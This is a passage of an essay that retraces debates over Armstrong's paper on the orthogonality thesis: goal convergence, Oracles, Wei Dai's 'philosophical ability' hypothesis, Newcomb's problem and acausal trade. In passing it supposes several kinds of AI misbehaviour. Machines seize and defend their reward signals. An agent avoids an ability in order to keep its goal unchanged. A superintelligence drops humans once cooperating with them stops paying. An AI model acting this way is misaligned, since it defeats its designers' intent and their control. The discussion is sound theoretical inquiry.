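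Armok_GoB also expected any such attractor to be mathematically simple, unrelated to complicated human values, and horrifying to humans. TheAncientGeek replied that simple principles can produce complicated values when they apply to complicated situations, just as simple physical laws can produce complicated objects. That may be right, but knowing that superintelligences would converge on a goal wouldn't be reassuring without knowing what the goal was.

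### Why failures might agree

People sometimes argue for convergence by saying that designers won't get the goals they aim for. Armstrong responds, "why not divergence?" If accidents and faulty programming keep spoiling the designers' plans, machines might end up with a much wider range of goals than anyone intended. In April, shminux suspected that the first AI's motives would be random, which also suggests divergence. In the final text of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong adds that he won't go deeper into the question, and that missing the intended goal is no argument for convergence.

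Mistakes with unrelated causes tend to scatter, but mistakes with a shared cause can cluster. If a hundred archers all have bows that pull to the left, their arrows will land close together in the wrong place. Anyone who expects superintelligences to converge on the same goals has to say what common cause would lead them there. A moral realist says it is the moral truth, which every sufficiently intelligent machine will discover.

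Machines might also converge for a reason unrelated to morality if, as Dmytry argued, they may tamper with their own measure of success. If one team rewarded its machine for curing diseases, another for making paperclips and a third for winning lawsuits, all three machines might take control of their reward signals and then defend them. Their goals could then be described as having converged, even though their builders had different aims.

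### A machine that only answers questions

Armstrong argues that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an Oracle, his term for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would think of possible actions, ask the Oracle what would result from each, and choose the one that served G best. If it wanted paperclips, it might ask how many would exist in twenty years if it bought a steel mill, and how many if it bribed a minister. Armstrong counts the pair as a superintelligent AI with goal G.

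He finds it hard to believe that Oracles are impossible, because any superintelligence must predict the results of its own actions. Convergence would mean that only machines with certain goals could have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. In the final text he directs this argument at "the convergence and indifference theses", where "indifference" is apparently a mistake for "incompleteness".

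The argument fits ordinary predictions, since a weather forecast is equally useful to a lifeboat crew and a smuggler. But a realist can agree that a superintelligence with any goal would predict well and still deny that it would answer every question. A chemist may know which poison leaves no trace and refuse to tell a murderer. If every superintelligence were like the chemist, there would be no Oracles in Armstrong's sense, even though the machines could still predict well. Armstrong's argument requires a machine that predicts superbly and answers regardless of who is asking, and he and the realist disagree about whether one can exist.

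A human-level AI paired with an Oracle might also be much less capable than the Oracle itself. A chess beginner with a perfect judge of positions would play superbly, because he could ask about every legal move. But nobody can list every way to increase the world's supply of paperclips, so a human-level AI might never think to ask about the best plan. It would do better if the Oracle could also suggest plans, which is a little more than Armstrong's definition requires.

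Armstrong also describes several ways to make an unwilling superintelligence serve goal G, such as having a committee of human-level AIs check its actions. He says that anyone who denies the thesis must expect all such methods to fail.

### How good at chess?

In both versions of the paper, Armstrong asks how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it "started feeding the hungry", a question he attributes to "an online commentator". It comes from *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, where the wording is "started trying to feed the hungry". Commenting on the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Paul Crowley said he was happy for Armstrong to credit him by name. Armstrong pointed out that Crowley was already in the acknowledgements and asked whether he also wanted his name beside the quotation. Crowley told him to do whatever was best for the paper, and the attribution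 stayed anonymous.

In the April thread, XiXiDu said that a computer built to beat every living human might feed the hungry so that it could play them. Another commenter thought it might instead kill everyone to stop them from producing more humans to beat. Robert Miles pointed out that a badly fed human would be a weaker opponent. In none of these examples would the computer feed people for their own sake.

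TheAncientGeek reversed Crowley's question, asking how good at chess the computer would have to be before it "started killing people or making paper clips". He said the argument was about what an artificial general intelligence would do. His retort is fair, because a chess program doesn't know that people exist and so is neither dangerous nor kind. Crowley's question shows that skill at one task doesn't make a machine moral, but realists expect morality from a mind that understands people and can reason about what matters. Armstrong can't learn much from a chess program about a superhuman AI as he defines it.

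### Wei Dai's philosophical ability

A commenter on the draft, almost certainly Wei Dai, proposed an ability that might make the difference. He called it "philosophical ability", meaning something like the ability to solve confusing problems that people can't easily put into formal terms. His hypothesis has two parts:

1. An agent needs philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some level of intelligence.
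2. The same ability reliably causes an agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one to have.

If both are true, every agent above that level has the same goal. Wei Dai argued that denying this possibility seemed to require more knowledge about the nature of philosophy than people have, but he didn't claim that both are true.

His hypothesis can hold even if designers know about it. A paperclip maximiser that learned what philosophical ability would do to it could refuse to acquire any. It would keep its goal but stay below the level of capability that requires philosophical ability, so all the agents above that level would still agree. This would be little comfort if the level were high, because a machine well below it could still be far more capable than any human.

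Armstrong agreed that nobody knew enough to rule out convergence, but said that nobody knew enough to call it likely either. He only wanted to show that it was very unlikely. Wei Dai replied that he should have written that people don't know enough to conclude that convergence is very unlikely. He thought it more likely than that, and reading the paper had hardly changed his mind.

Armstrong called this an extraordinary claim that an undefined ability leads, for unexplained reasons, to an undefined goal. He rewrote the hypothesis with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability" and asked why the original was any different. He said he was asking seriously, because he consistently failed to understand this part of the argument, although he could sense its outline in most of the counterarguments he met.

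Wei Dai answered that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is similar in some ways to the question of which final goals it should have. Both are about what one ought to do, unlike most of mathematics. He also saw a correlation among the intelligences we know or can clearly reason about, such as humans, animals, existing narrow AIs and idealised utility maximisers. Those that can improve their decision theory by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. The only explanation he could see, apart from coincidence, was that one ability was responsible for both. He said this left open whether philosophical ability, given enough computing power, would lead agents to the same goal.

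The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only humans on his list do either thing. Humans are also the only ones on the list that cook, and that doesn't imply that a superintelligence must cook. Still, Wei Dai had given Armstrong the reason he asked for. An ability to work out how one ought to choose could plausibly extend to working out what one ought to want.

He added that philosophers tend to dislike anything arbitrary, and that the "ultimate philosopher" might decide that every goal is arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. The commenter who saw no benefit to an agent in avoiding arbitrary goals suspected that humans philosophise about their goals because they can't see them clearly. On this view, the inquiry can go wrong when people look for a universal goal instead of what they themselves want.

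### Improving a decision theory without changing a goal

Wei Dai replied that an agent whose goal was immune to philosophy would not change its decision theory for philosophical reasons either, "which potentially limits its power". His opponent answered with Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a very reliable predictor offers an agent an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

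Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Taking both boxes can't change what is already in them, so the agent takes both and nearly always leaves with $1,000. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were also settling the predictor's calculation of what it would do, so it takes only the closed box and nearly always gets the million.

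Suppose an agent using causal decision theory learns on Monday that the predictor will examine it on Tuesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to take one box will cause the predictor to fill that box, so the agent rewrites itself. It has adopted a better way of choosing because it wants to make money, without any philosophy about what it ought to want.

But Wei Dai had anticipated this case. The agent has no causal reason to prepare for predictions made before Monday, because nothing it does now can affect them. It will rewrite itself to take one box for later predictions but keep taking both boxes for earlier ones. Wei Dai called the result XDT and said that the agent would be stuck with it. Somebody thinking philosophically might notice that the date of the prediction shouldn't matter, but the agent's rules give it no reason to act on this.

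Wei Dai's opponent accepted the correction but said the example still showed that an agent with a fixed goal can change its decision theory to serve that goal. Both points seem right. The flaw in XDT could put an agent at a disadvantage, but Wei Dai's argument requires the flaw to keep the agent from becoming superintelligent, and he claimed only that it might limit the agent's power.

### What became of the objection

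Armstrong later found what he called "the sketch of an argument" in an older post by Wei Dai. As he understood it, the argument was that some decision theories are objectively worse than others, so it is at least possible that one is objectively best. He noted that some systems of mathematical axioms are worse than others because they are contradictory, but that this doesn't show that there is a best one. He thought that much philosophical progress, like mathematical progress, consists of working out the consequences of assumptions. The rest seemed to him to be about making better decisions given a goal, not about having better goals.

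The last of these objections is the most damaging because it undermines the analogy between the two kinds of "ought". An agent that wants paperclips isn't failing by its own standard, unlike an agent that loses money by taking the wrong box. Armstrong still conceded that Wei Dai's argument was "at least an argument" and that it gave some small evidence for convergence, and he said he would try to work out whether to include it in the paper.

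The final text of *General purpose intelligence* never mentions philosophical ability and still calls convergence "very unlikely". The new requirement about self-improvement comes closest to Wei Dai's hypothesis, which implies that an agent can keep only some goals if it improves itself past a certain level. But Armstrong lists this only as something his opponents must believe, and the only reason he gives to think it false is that the agent would want to preserve its goal.

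Wei Dai had also criticised a list near the end of the paper, which gave seven things that a person must believe to deny the thesis, such as that nobody can build an Oracle. He said that his hypothesis would explain many of them, and that the rest didn't seem very unlikely anyway. A long list of strange consequences needn't make a view very improbable, because many of them may follow from a single hypothesis. For illustration, if each of seven independent claims has a one-in-three chance, the chance that all are true is 1 in 2,187. If instead five of them follow from a single hypothesis with a 10 per cent chance, and the other two have an 80 per cent chance each, the chance of all seven is at least 6 per cent. Armstrong kept the list with only small changes.

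He could have put the burden of proof on people who expect moral machines by saying that nobody had yet given a good reason to expect convergence, instead of calling it very unlikely. Wei Dai could have accepted that weaker claim.

One footnote in the final text, taken from the amendment post that was probably Diego Caleiro's, bears on the hypothesis. If AIs above a certain level of intelligence must converge on the same goals, people could build a society of AIs that all stay below that level. If these AIs were closely linked, they might form a "superorganism" that is highly intelligent as a whole and has whatever goal its builders choose. This would work if convergence depended on each member's intelligence. Wei Dai could reply that the society faces the same choice as a single machine. Without philosophical ability, it can't improve beyond the level where that ability is necessary. If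 its members develop the ability together, as people in a university do, it may reconsider its goal.

### Other routes to convergence

Tyler, if he was the commenter, thought that evolution would lead machines to morality. He cited familiar explanations of cooperation: animals return favours and help relatives, and cheats lose their reputations and partners. He expected machines to be social too, and to go on evolving through culture. His opponent objected that somebody might build a single AI on one computer, with no population for evolution to work on, and added that many hunter-gatherer groups were loyal to their own members and almost constantly at war with their neighbours. Tyler conceded that high morality seemed "reasonably compatible with some ant-squishing", and said that his point was about moral attractors, "not the fate of humans".

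Armstrong answers this argument in his final text but not in the draft. He accepts that agents with very different final goals will find it useful to gain power, become more intelligent and cooperate with "other agents of similar ability". He says these are only instrumental goals, and adds in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. Humans would not be similar in ability to a superintelligence, so it might drop them first. Tyler's comments may have prompted the passage, though other readers had also raised the advantages of cooperation.

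The commenter called David, who had asked how diverse human motivation really is, was probably the philosopher David Pearce. A reader of the final text of *General purpose intelligence* mentioned arguing about orthogonality with a forum user called davidpearce. David imagined living beings that learn to rewrite their genes and control their capacity for pleasure. He thought they needn't all become like heroin addicts, but might all choose lives of intelligent happiness at different intensities. He argued that beings with experiences universally find bliss more valuable than agony, whatever the correct theory of value. He said only that people didn't know enough to rule out convergence, whereas Müller drew a conclusion about every real superintelligence from good and bad feelings. David also allowed that orthogonality was plausible for an artificial intelligence that rapidly improved itself.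 His argument is about creatures that feel, and a machine without feelings would have no pleasure to pursue.

One commenter wondered whether very powerful agents would all end up serving an average of their goals, by trading even with agents they could never meet or communicate with. Suppose that one superintelligence wants paperclips and another, in a distant part of the universe, wants staples. If each can predict the other's reasoning well enough, each might make some of what the other wants, expecting the other to do the same. Others replied that only the machines' behaviour would converge, since the first would still care about nothing but paperclips. One of them explained that people wouldn't have to worry about giving a machine the wrong goal if all machines came to share the same goal, but that with trade each machine's goal still affects the bargain, so a badly chosen goal would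 make the shared result worse.
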